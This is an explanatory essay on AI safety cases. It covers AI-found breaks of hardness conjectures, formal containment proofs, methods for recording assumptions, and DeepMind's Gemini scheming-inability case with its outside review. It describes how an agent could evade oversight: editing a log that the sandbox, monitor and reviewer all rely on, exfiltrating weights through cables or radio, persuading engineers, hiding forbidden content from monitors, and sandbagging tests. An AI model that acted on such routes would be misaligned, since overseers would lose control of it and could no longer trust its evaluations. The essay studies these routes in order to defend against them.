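On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies integers in o(n log n) steps. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that his own O(n log n) bound "was widely believed to be optimal". He adds that most of the other startling results OpenAI released with the algorithm "were at least supposed to be true", but this one was not. After two weeks of hard work he understood only a small fraction of the paper presenting the algorithm,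 while an AI model seemed to read and understand it in minutes.

The new algorithm takes about n (log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is 2^-182 in the first version. Ignoring constant factors, this saves roughly one step in 10^54 for numbers a billion billion bits long. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for this or the other results in the release. A safety case that gave n log n as an absolute limit would have had a false premise, but nobody could have exploited the difference.

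Later that month, another conjecture was refuted in much the same way. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many other results about the difficulty of problems assume it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, posted on 26 October, announced that the hypothesis is false. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility if the puzzle has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses; no computer could store a larger puzzle.

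#### A conjecture in everyday use

At the end of November, Anthropic published an AI-discovered attack on a conjecture that people rely on. Some newer encryption is based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions or more. NIST, the American standards agency, chose several lattice-based schemes because they seemed likely to resist quantum computers, which will break RSA if they become large enough. Chrome and Safari already support one of these schemes, ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it in their messaging protocols (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

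NIST's schemes use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save space and time. Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits that structure, and its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially, like n^(O(log n)), where n measures the size of each structured block. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. When NIST chose its schemes, he had asked why people didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

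Nobody can use the attack today. It is faster than older attacks only when n is very large, and ML-KEM fixes n at 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. The group expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the real schemes easier to break. Researchers have already used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to design slightly faster non-quantum attacks on structured lattices.

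Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. Designers had accepted the extra structure for efficiency, assuming it was safe, and that assumption failed.

#### From conjecture to theorem

AI can also turn a conjecture about difficulty into a proved limit. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and since 1965 the standard method has taken about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes OpenAI's proof that the true minimum is about N times the square root of log N. No future discovery can beat that minimum using a linear circuit, in which each step multiplies two values by constants and adds the results, but the proof does not cover programs that use other operations.

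### Marking a conjecture in a safety case

Most everyday cryptography depends on unproven conjectures that certain problems are hard. RSA depends on factoring, elliptic-curve signatures on a different problem in number theory, and ML-KEM on structured lattices. The stored passwords in Yudkowsky's example depend on a hash function that nobody knows how to reverse. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't prove these conjectures. It would show that certain problems have some hard instances, but a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

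A safety case should label each of these premises as a conjecture and keep it apart from the proved ones. "The data is encrypted" isn't enough. Suppose the company with the coding agent sends copies of the model's weights between two data centres. Its entry might read:

- **Conjecture:** nobody can solve the lattice problem behind ML-KEM-1024, with an ordinary or a quantum computer, while the weights are worth stealing.
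- **Evidence:** the best attack known in December 2026 is far beyond any computer. People and AI systems have both searched for better ones.
- **If it is false:** anyone who recorded the traffic can read the weights. Changing the encryption later will not protect traffic that someone has already recorded.

CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and making each scheme easy to replace. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid is well worth having, but the two schemes' failures are not independent, because the mathematical ability that lets an adversary break one would probably help it break the other.

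The group also asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. These results would be better evidence than decades of failed human attempts if the adversary is an AI of similar ability, but much weaker evidence if it is a later, more capable one.

The company could also avoid relying on the conjecture by using a one-time pad. A terabyte of weights would need a terabyte of random key, which someone would have to carry to the other data centre and guard. This may be reasonable for a single important transfer, but it would probably be too much trouble for daily traffic, where the company would have to accept the conjecture.

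### Proving that AI systems are safe

In their 2023 paper *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed basing AI safety on mathematical proof. They argued that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible, and that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that the program meets their specification, then run the program only if a simple, trusted checker accepted the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend this approach to hardware, and to use AI to turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code that can be verified this way.

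David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader version in 2024, called "guaranteed safe AI". *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) summarises the framework as having three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

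The main objection is to the world model. A programming language can be defined exactly, so a verifier can reason about everything a program will do under that definition, but nobody has an exact definition of a city or a human body. Proving that a new molecule won't harm anyone would require a mathematical model of human biology, and the model's accuracy could be checked only by experiment, not by proof. seL4's developers accept that proofs about even their much simpler system always depend on some assumptions about the physical world.

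An adversary makes errors in the model more dangerous. An AI whose goal conflicts with real safety will favour plans for which the model is wrong, just as Turner's actor favours plans that its grader misjudges.

Supporters can reply that a useful model doesn't have to predict everything. The claim that a valve never lets through more than ten litres a minute is much easier to test than a prediction of its flow at every moment, and it may be enough to prove that a tank can't overflow. It is much harder to find a similarly simple bound for what people will do after reading an AI's advice.

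#### Where the work stands in 2026

Guarantees for the wider world are still mostly a research goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends research on world models with formal guarantees. Results exist for the narrower problem of controlling what an AI agent can do through a particular piece of software.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved such a result for PocketFlow, a small program that connects language models to tools. They don't try to prove anything about the model, which they treat as a procedure with no contents that may return any action from a fixed list of types. The proof shows that for every sequence of actions, the software lets through only effects that its policy allows. A smarter AI can't get a forbidden effect past the software, because the proof already covers every sequence it could choose.

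The paper compares this to a reactor whose control rods fall by gravity when the power fails. Language models wrote much of the specification and proof, which removes some of the enormous labour of formal verification. A computer can check the proof, but people still have to decide whether the policy is the one they want.

The guarantee depends on what Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity", the assumption that everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the verified software. Bugs in the programming language, the operating system or the hardware can make this assumption false. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let users gain privileges they shouldn't have. They therefore recommend also running the verified software inside an ordinary sandbox.

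*Proof-Carrying Contracts* takes a related approach, in which an agent must supply a proof before a protected operation runs. This doesn't require a model of the agent's reasoning either, but it does require a correct description of every relevant change while the operation runs, including changes that other people or programs make.

A proof like Moon and Varshney's could establish that the company's coding agent never opens a network connection through its tools. The agent would still be allowed to write code, since that is its job. If an engineer later runs that code on a machine with internet access, the code could open a connection without contradicting the theorem.

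## How to state assumptions and count the doubt in them

If the company relies on the assumption that nobody will run the agent's code on a machine with internet access, somebody has to write that assumption down, give a reason to believe it, and notice if it stops being true.

Methods for doing this range from a simple habit to a long form. The longer ones require safety case authors to write more about each assumption, but no method can record an assumption nobody has thought of.

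### Flagging premises

The simplest method is to point out, during a discussion, which premises an argument depends on. In the example from Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises*, someone objects that a safety scheme will fail because X will go wrong, and the designer replies that X will be fine because of Y and Z. The designer should then highlight Y and Z as claims that people may need to debate separately, especially if many people doubt them.

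Suppose a reviewer worries that the coding agent will send its weights out through the code repository. An engineer replies that a scanner blocks large files and that the weights are a large file. The engineer should flag both premises as assumptions. But the reply also depends on an unstated third premise, that the agent can't split the weights into small pieces, and someone has to notice that premise before it can be flagged.

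A long list of flagged premises can also make a sound argument look weak. Arbital therefore tells readers to learn about the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people break a claim into many stages, give each a middling probability, and multiply these to get a very low probability for the whole claim.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

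Multiplying is valid, because the chance that A and B both happen is exactly the chance of A times the chance of B given A. But a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver had pictured in August, and people find it hard to revise their view that far for events they are only imagining. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, overlook ways to skip a stage, and add more stages when they want a low answer. Trump skipped a stage by winning enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention.

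A reviewer can reject a good safety case by giving each of its twenty premises a 90% chance of being true and multiplying, which leaves only a 12% chance that all of them are true. The reviewer may have chosen 90% only because 99% sounded arrogant. Safety case writers can make the same mistake in their own favour by describing an attack as ten stages with a 50% chance each, which gives the attacker about one chance in 1,000. A capable adversary would look for ways to skip stages, and one that had managed the first nine could probably manage the tenth.

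Arbital adds that the opposite claim also depends on premises. If a safety case lists its premises, the counter-case should too, or readers will compare a long list with an empty one.

### Diagrams and side-claims

Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York in the 1990s, represents a safety case as a diagram. Rectangles contain the claims, and arrows lead down from them to circles that contain the evidence. Two other symbols show what the argument takes for granted. A context node gives background, such as the definition of a term or the version of a system. An assumption node, an oval marked with an A, contains a statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported.

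In a diagram for the coding agent, an assumption node might read "the agent's servers have no network access". A reviewer can see which claim it belongs to and knows that it also applies to everything below that claim. But an assumption node has no nodes beneath it, so the diagram doesn't show why the authors believe the statement, how sure they are or who would notice if it became false. Assumptions can be even harder to spot in context nodes. "The agent is version 3, with the permissions in the appendix" looks like a definition, but it is also a claim that nobody has given the agent more permissions since.

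Assurance 2.0, designed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires authors to support more of these statements. Each step of the argument needs a side-claim stating why it is valid. In the insulin pump example, a side-claim would state that the hazard log is complete, and authors looking for evidence of this might have found the missing allergy hazard.

The top-level claim should follow from the other claims and side-claims by logic alone, so that all the doubt is about particular statements that people can attack. Reviewers first check that the argument is valid and the evidence is good. They then look for defeaters, and finally judge whether the remaining doubts matter.

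They also weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a weak model would fail a hacking test 95% of the time, and a strong model that is sandbagging would fail it 90% of the time. A failure is only about 1.06 times as likely from the weak model as from the strong one, so it is almost no evidence of weakness.

A side-claim that is easy to write can contain as much doubt as the whole safety case. For example, "These four controls are jointly sufficient" is extremely hard to support against an adversary that may know an attack that none of them blocks.

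### Recording what people don't understand

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues extended Assurance 2.0 in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They argue that a good safety case used to be enough evidence that its authors understood their system. That is less true now that developers are in a hurry and AI can write convincing documents that no person understands.

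One of their additions is a search for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that people know to be false but that help them understand something, like the frictionless surfaces in physics textbooks. Unlike an ordinary assumption, which may turn out to be true, a felicitous falsehood is already known to be false, so the people writing a safety case have to show that it is true enough for the decision they are making.

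Whether an assumption is accurate enough depends on who is looking for where it is wrong. A programmer who wrote a password checker assumed that he could ignore how long it took to run. That was accurate enough for a user who mistypes a password, but not for a cryptographer who measures the program's response times.

Another addition is a register of what the decision-maker doesn't understand. For each entry, the decision-maker records how well they understand it (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If it does, they have to learn more, explain why they trust someone else's understanding, or not decide. In one of the register's tests, an expert plants an error in the safety case and the decision-maker has to find it.

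#### The robot company

A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks, with help from a team leader and the method's developer. In their invented scenario, RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people, wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its product code. The team first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's published argument that the model couldn't scheme well enough to cause severe harm, but found defeaters they couldn't answer. So they limited the agent to one department, added controls, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work.

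Their top-level claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months of use. Unacceptable harm meant a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. They allowed 1 in 20,000 for human malice and 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and scheming, which adds up to 1 in 10,000. The team acknowledged in its list of 18 defeaters that this figure wasn't derived from anything.

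The team inherited from DeepMind the assumption that human oversight works as well against an AI as against employees. Their most useful change was to replace it, because no measurement supported it. The new claim is that the checks catch at least a stated share of harmful code changes planted by an adversary who codes at least as well as the best reviewer and knows the whole review process. An experiment could test this. The claim covers only a tested combination of model version, supporting software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but not merge it until RobotCorp has repeated the tests.

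The checks include several automated tools, in case one misses something. Barrett and colleagues note that if the agent helped write the tools, they could all miss the same things, so RobotCorp would not count such tools as independent.

The team examined four simplifications from DeepMind's argument, including the use of human stealth as a stand-in for AI stealth. None was true enough to keep, so the team turned three into defeaters, having already replaced the fourth. It also compared its safety case with British government guidance on disloyal employees, and found that it had overlooked the possibility that an AI could influence staff or help a malicious outsider get at data.

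In the registers, one team member admitted to understanding only the role of the oversight controls' claimed performance, although the decision depended on it. Another didn't understand at all where the 1 in 10,000 figure came from. A third had only a vague grasp of Gemini's internal design but judged that the decision didn't depend on it. The first also wrote that the oversight argument seemed suspiciously complete, because a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

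Much of RobotCorp's evidence is marked "to be gathered", and nobody took the tests of understanding. The trial is therefore good evidence that the method helps people find gaps, but no evidence about whether they would make safer decisions.

#### A system that nobody has built

The second trial applied the method to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The team summarised the book's argument as four sub-claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to sign a treaty against building superintelligence. The team pointed out that the case for a treaty needs two more claims, which the book argues much less fully: that a treaty is the best remedy, and that governments need it now.

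Barrett and colleagues found that simplifications matter even more for superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. Regulators can rely on older reactors, tested components and mature theory when they assess a new reactor of a familiar kind. For superintelligence they would have only analogies and theoretical arguments, and a reviewer could judge the quality of the reasoning but couldn't check whether its conclusion was correct.

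The team judged that "capability scales with compute and data" has been true enough so far but may not stay true all the way to superintelligence. They accepted three other simplifications, including modelling AIs trained by reinforcement learning as seeking power. This seems too generous. Calling a simplification true enough requires some idea of how far it is from the truth, and critics like Pope would say that the one about power-seeking is very far from it. The team ran out of time to write the statement of personal understanding for this case.

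### What follows if an assumption lacks support

A company could fill in all these forms, find that it can't justify a crucial assumption, and carry on anyway. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed a rule against this for safety cases that rely on evaluations. In such a safety case, the developers think of ways that a model could cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are stand-ins for the harmful ones. If the model can't do the proxy tasks, they conclude that it is safe. For a model that already exists, this needs at least three assumptions:

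- The evaluators have considered every relevant way that the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities well enough.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the threat is people misusing the model. Evaluators then only have to be better than the attackers, and they can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. The assumptions are much harder to justify for an AI acting on its own, because it may notice routes that people miss, do the dangerous task in an inhuman way that doesn't require the skill the proxy task tests, or deliberately underperform.

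Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives an example of the third assumption failing. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The first result, though an accurate record of that test, was a very bad estimate of the model's ability.

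To forecast the abilities of future models, developers look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to see before the dangerous ones. This needs seven assumptions, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought that developers could justify few of them:

| Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|
| The list of threats covers the next models | Perhaps one day for misuse, but not for an AI acting on its own |
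| The proxy tasks measure the precursors | As hard as for existing models |
| Dangerous abilities can't appear without the precursors | Not rigorously |
| The evaluators draw out the precursors well enough | As hard as for existing models |
| The precursors appear early enough to give a warning | No, because nobody can predict the gap |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
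| The forecasts are accurate | Not without a track record |

Under their rule, developers would publish their assumptions and justifications, except for details that would help attackers, and outside experts would review them. Development would have to stop if the evaluations showed too much danger, or if developers failed to list their assumptions or justify them adequately. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

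Barnett and Thiergart judge that a developer of highly capable AI could not meet this standard if it relied on evaluations alone. The rule would therefore halt that developer's work, which may be the right result. A bigger weakness is that developers gain by leaving their least defensible assumptions off the list, so reviewers need the power to add to it.

#### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released on 10 July 2025, contains a weaker version of this rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

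Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most advanced models, must write a report on each model. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if one of those conditions arises, if the model's abilities or uses change materially, if a serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one, or if new findings undermine the evaluations.

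A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities have not changed. It must also leave a safety margin in case evaluations miss abilities or someone gets around the safeguards. If it no longer finds the risks acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, as necessary.

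The main gap is the word "foreseeable", because a more capable adversary might break the justification in a way that the company could not foresee. The company has a general duty to update a report when there are reasonable grounds to think its justification has failed. That duty covers some of these cases, but only after somebody notices. The company also doesn't have to name a person or device to watch for each condition on its list.

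### A sample entry

The best parts of these methods fit into one table. Suppose the company tests a new version of its coding agent on four servers in a locked room, and engineers carry files in and out on a drive. The assumption "The model has no network access" is too vague to check, so the first step is to reword it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | No program on the four servers can exchange data with a machine outside the room, except in files that an engineer carries on the approved drive. |
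| Claims that rest on it | The agent can't send its weights out over a network. It can't get help from other AI systems. It can't look up the test tasks online, so its scores are valid. |
| What could make it false by accident | A technician plugs in a cable during a repair. An update switches on a wireless chip. |
| Who could make it false on purpose | The agent, an engineer whom it persuades, or an outside attacker with an accomplice in the company. |
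| Ability needed | To use a cable that someone left plugged in: very little. To exploit the servers' remote-management chip: expert skill. To send radio signals from the circuits: unknown. |
| Evidence | Two technicians removed the wireless cards and inspected every socket on 4 December 2026. A red team tried for a week to send data out and failed. |
| Not understood | What the remote-management chip does when the server is off. The decision depends on this, so testing can't start until an expert has disabled the chip. |
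| Monitoring | A device outside the servers sounds an alarm if it detects network traffic or radio signals. Someone from another team inspects the room every week. |
| If it is false | Cut the power, assume that the weights have leaked, and withdraw all three claims. |
| Expiry date | 7 March 2027, or sooner if anyone changes the model, its supporting software, its permissions or the hardware. |

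The second row shows that one cable could make three claims false at once, so the authors can't use any of the three as a backup for another. Nobody knows how much ability it takes to send radio signals from the circuits, so the company can either shield the room or include that doubt in its risk estimate.

The monitoring device is separate because an agent that had taken over the servers could switch off an alarm that ran on them. The row on what to do if the assumption is false follows a suggestion from another field. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) want institutions that use AI to judge job applicants or patients to state in advance what they will do if the justification fails. They might narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim, or reconsider past decisions.

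The March expiry date limits how long the company can rely on the assumption without rechecking it. The assumption could still be false before then.

### Counting the doubt

Even a well-supported assumption may be false, and the chance that it is false can matter more than all the risks the safety case calculates. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the example of a new particle collider at CERN. Physicists had argued that the collider had an extremely small chance of destroying the Earth. Ord and his colleagues pointed out that a figure like one in a billion is the chance of disaster if the argument is correct, and that expert arguments are flawed much more often than one time in a billion.

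In 1954, for example, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to have the force of about six million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. It did contribute, and the force was 15 million tons.

Let A be the statement that all the assumptions in a safety case are true. Then

P(harm) = P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(harm given not-A) × P(not-A)

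Suppose the safety case shows that the chance of harm is 10^-6 if A is true, and its authors are 99% confident in A. The total then depends almost entirely on what happens if A is false:

| P(harm given not-A) | P(harm) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10^-4 |
| 1 | 0.99 × 10^-6 + 1 × 0.01 ≈ 10^-2 |

The first row fits many accidents. For example, a technician leaves a cable plugged in, but usually nothing harmful travels along it. The second row fits an adversary that wants to get the weights out and checks every socket, because it will turn almost any false assumption into harm. The doubt is 1% in both rows, but the risk is 100 times as high in the second.

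A value of 1 is the worst case. The true value may be lower, because the agent may not want to escape or may miss the cable, but authors who use a lower value need evidence for it. If their adversary model lists the agent's skill as "unknown", they can't assume that it will miss the cable.

If better engineering reduced the 10^-6 to 10^-9, the total in the second row would still be about 1%. To bring that total down to 10^-4, the authors would have to be about 99.99% confident in their assumptions.

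Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues reached a similar result for safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down reactors. Suppose an assessor is confident, with a doubt of x, that a program fails less often than a fraction y of the times it is needed. In the worst case, the program always fails if the assessor is wrong. The chance that it fails the next time is then at most

x + y − xy

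With x = 0.01 and y = 10^-6, this is again about 1%. An assessor who wants to promise at most one failure in 1,000, by arguing that the true rate is below one in 10,000, needs to be 99.91% confident in that argument. This is pessimistic for ordinary software, since few programs fail every time, but much closer to realistic for an adversary that can repeat whatever works.

#### Twenty assumptions

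If a safety case has 20 independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For that chance to reach 99%, each assumption would have to be about 99.95% likely.

If a safety case rests on 20 independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 82%. That figure is too low if the assumptions tend to be true or false together. If they always were, the chance would be 99%. It can never be lower than 80%, because the chance that at least one assumption is false is at most 20 times 1%, or 20%. The probability of each assumption matters more than how the assumptions are related. If each were 95% likely, the chance that all 20 independent assumptions are true would be only 36%.

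Ten independent assumptions at 99% each have about a 90% chance of all being true. But splitting one assumption into five and giving each part 99% makes the safety case look riskier, although the system hasn't changed. This is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Authors can check for it by judging the probability of each assumption as if the earlier ones were true, and by comparing the product with how often similar arguments have held up. They can also change the system so that the case needs fewer assumptions. For example, a system that hashes stored passwords relies less on the assumption that nobody will steal the password database.

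*Justification and the Growth of Error* (Roush, 2013) describes a puzzle about this kind of counting. Most people accept that every added step of reasoning adds a chance of error, yet they also think that checking a proof or consulting an expert makes them more reliable, even though it adds steps. In a safety case, a step is one more assumption if the argument fails whenever the step is wrong, but it works like a second barrier if it gives another chance to catch a mistake.

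#### Three barriers

Suppose an agent has to get past a sandbox, an automated monitor and a human reviewer, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If whatever defeats one barrier also defeats the other two, they fail together 10% of the time. Testing each barrier separately would give the same results in both cases.

The true figure may be somewhere in between. The agent might have a method that works on all three barriers, such as editing a log file they all rely on. If the chance of that is 1% and the barriers are otherwise independent, the chance that the agent gets past all three is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood similarly found that a second argument for the same claim adds less confidence than it seems to if both arguments might share a false assumption.

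Adding a fourth barrier that fails 10% of the time and relies on the same log file would only reduce the 1.1% to about 1.0%. Halving the chance that the agent has a common method would reduce the 1.1% to 0.6%, so the company should probably protect the log file first.

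## How broad a safety claim may be

A company can also reduce the doubt in a safety case by claiming less. For example, it could claim that its agent can't get its weights out of a locked room this month, instead of claiming that no AI agent could ever steal its own weights. The broader claim implies the narrower one, so the narrower one is at least as likely to be true, and it takes far less evidence to support.

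A conservative safety case makes a narrow claim but considers a long list of threats. The claim covers only what the evidence supports, while the list includes every threat that nobody has ruled out. Suppose a company has good evidence that its coding agent can't open a network connection from the locked room, but doesn't know whether the agent could persuade an engineer to carry a file out of the room. The company may claim that the network is closed, but it has to plan as if the agent could persuade the engineer. Missing evidence counts against the system in both cases because a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

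### What a scope statement fixes

A scope statement sets the limits of the top-level claim. For the coding agent it might look like this:

| What it fixes | Entry |
|---|---|
| The harm and its size | Someone outside the company gets enough of the weights to run the model. Faulty code and leaked customer data are not part of this claim. |
| The system | Version 3 of the model with its supporting software, a code editor and a test runner. It has no web search and keeps no memory between sessions. |
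| The setting | Four servers in a locked room, with files going in and out on one approved drive. |
| The users | Twelve named engineers. Nobody else gives the agent tasks or reads its output. |
| The duration | 7 December 2026 to 7 March 2027. |
| Events that void the claim | A new model version, tool or permission; a new user; a test result that shows the agent is better at persuasion or hacking than the authors assumed; an escape by a similar model elsewhere. |

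The table includes memory because an agent that keeps notes can learn about its surroundings gradually, which single-session tests won't reveal. The duration also needs care, since an agent's work can outlast the period in the claim. Barrett and colleagues list code already in shipped products as one of the timing problems for RobotCorp, the invented robot company.

Faulty code is still dangerous if the claim leaves it out, so another safety case has to cover it, and the scope statement should specify which one.

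### DeepMind's argument that Gemini couldn't scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside review of it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Some of the same people later ran the RobotCorp trial.

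DeepMind's case is an inability argument. It avoids the harder problem of showing that Gemini has good goals, and argues instead that a Gemini with bad goals couldn't do much about them. The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. The argument runs:

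1. A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

DeepMind supported the requirement for stealth by comparing the model with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company or taking it over, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. DeepMind supported the requirement for situational awareness by citing a consensus among experts.

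To support the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion and alter or delete the traces before anyone detects it. In another, it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system misses it. Gemini did poorly on both. Current models did better at influencing people, swaying human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

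In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model must realise that it can't finish its task unless it changes a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Gemini didn't reliably manage these either. DeepMind reported that the March 2025 version had not reached its alert threshold, a warning level below the one DeepMind considers dangerous.

The argument requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so it fails only if DeepMind is wrong about both. But the two errors may not be independent, because a sandbagging model could deliberately fail both sets of tests.

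#### The caveats DeepMind gave

Phuong and colleagues listed many of the defeaters themselves. Several are about the comparison with employees:

- A model might write code that no reviewer can follow, and so need very little stealth.
- It might act too fast for people to intervene, or have many more opportunities to cause harm than any employee.
- A company might oversee AI less closely than it oversees staff, because the AI produces too much code to review or because close review costs too much.

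Other caveats are about the tests. The tasks may be too hard or too specific to reveal much about real sabotage. The model may have underperformed deliberately, or because it lacked good supporting software. DeepMind had few human scores for comparison and advised readers to take them "with a pinch of salt". It also called its pass marks "somewhat arbitrary".

DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. It did not estimate how much risk the open defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

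### What the outside reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months assessing the case with Assurance 2.0, or roughly four person-months in total. They contacted DeepMind only to clarify the intent of the top-level claim beforehand and to invite comments on a draft near the end. The published review doesn't include a reply from DeepMind.

All six reviewers first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. Their combined notes already contained many of the problems raised in the final review. They spent much of the remaining time reconstructing material that DeepMind hadn't published, such as a description of the whole system and an analysis of how it could cause harm. The reviewers write that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

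#### A claim broader than its support

The top-level claim in the diagram of DeepMind's argument is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, and the abstract says only that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of it. Read literally, the claim in the diagram also covers a model that makes a disastrous mistake or helps a criminal. The reviewers understood this breadth to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. In that case, the whole claim depends on the oversight, which DeepMind hardly described.

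DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the case. In its broader paper on AGI safety, it called severe harms "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. That would include human extinction but not a fatal crash by a self-driving car. The reviewers couldn't assess a claim so loosely defined, so they chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

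"Internal deployment" was just as open to interpretation. It could mean that some researchers at Google DeepMind use the model, or that all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees do, including those who maintain Android, Chrome and Google Cloud. A bad change to Chrome could reach billions of people.

The description of the system was also incomplete. The reviewers' own model of a realistic deployment has eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who approve the work. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of these, the language model. The other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, a prompt might reveal where the model is running, and a series of steps that each look harmless might add up to something no monitor flags.

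The safety case's period of validity was also a problem, because the case depended on the model lacking abilities that DeepMind was working to improve. Planning, awareness of context and an understanding of what other people believe make an AI product more useful, but they also make a model better at scheming. The reviewers wanted the case to state which observed behaviour would make it invalid, as well as how many months it should last.

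#### Harm without stealth

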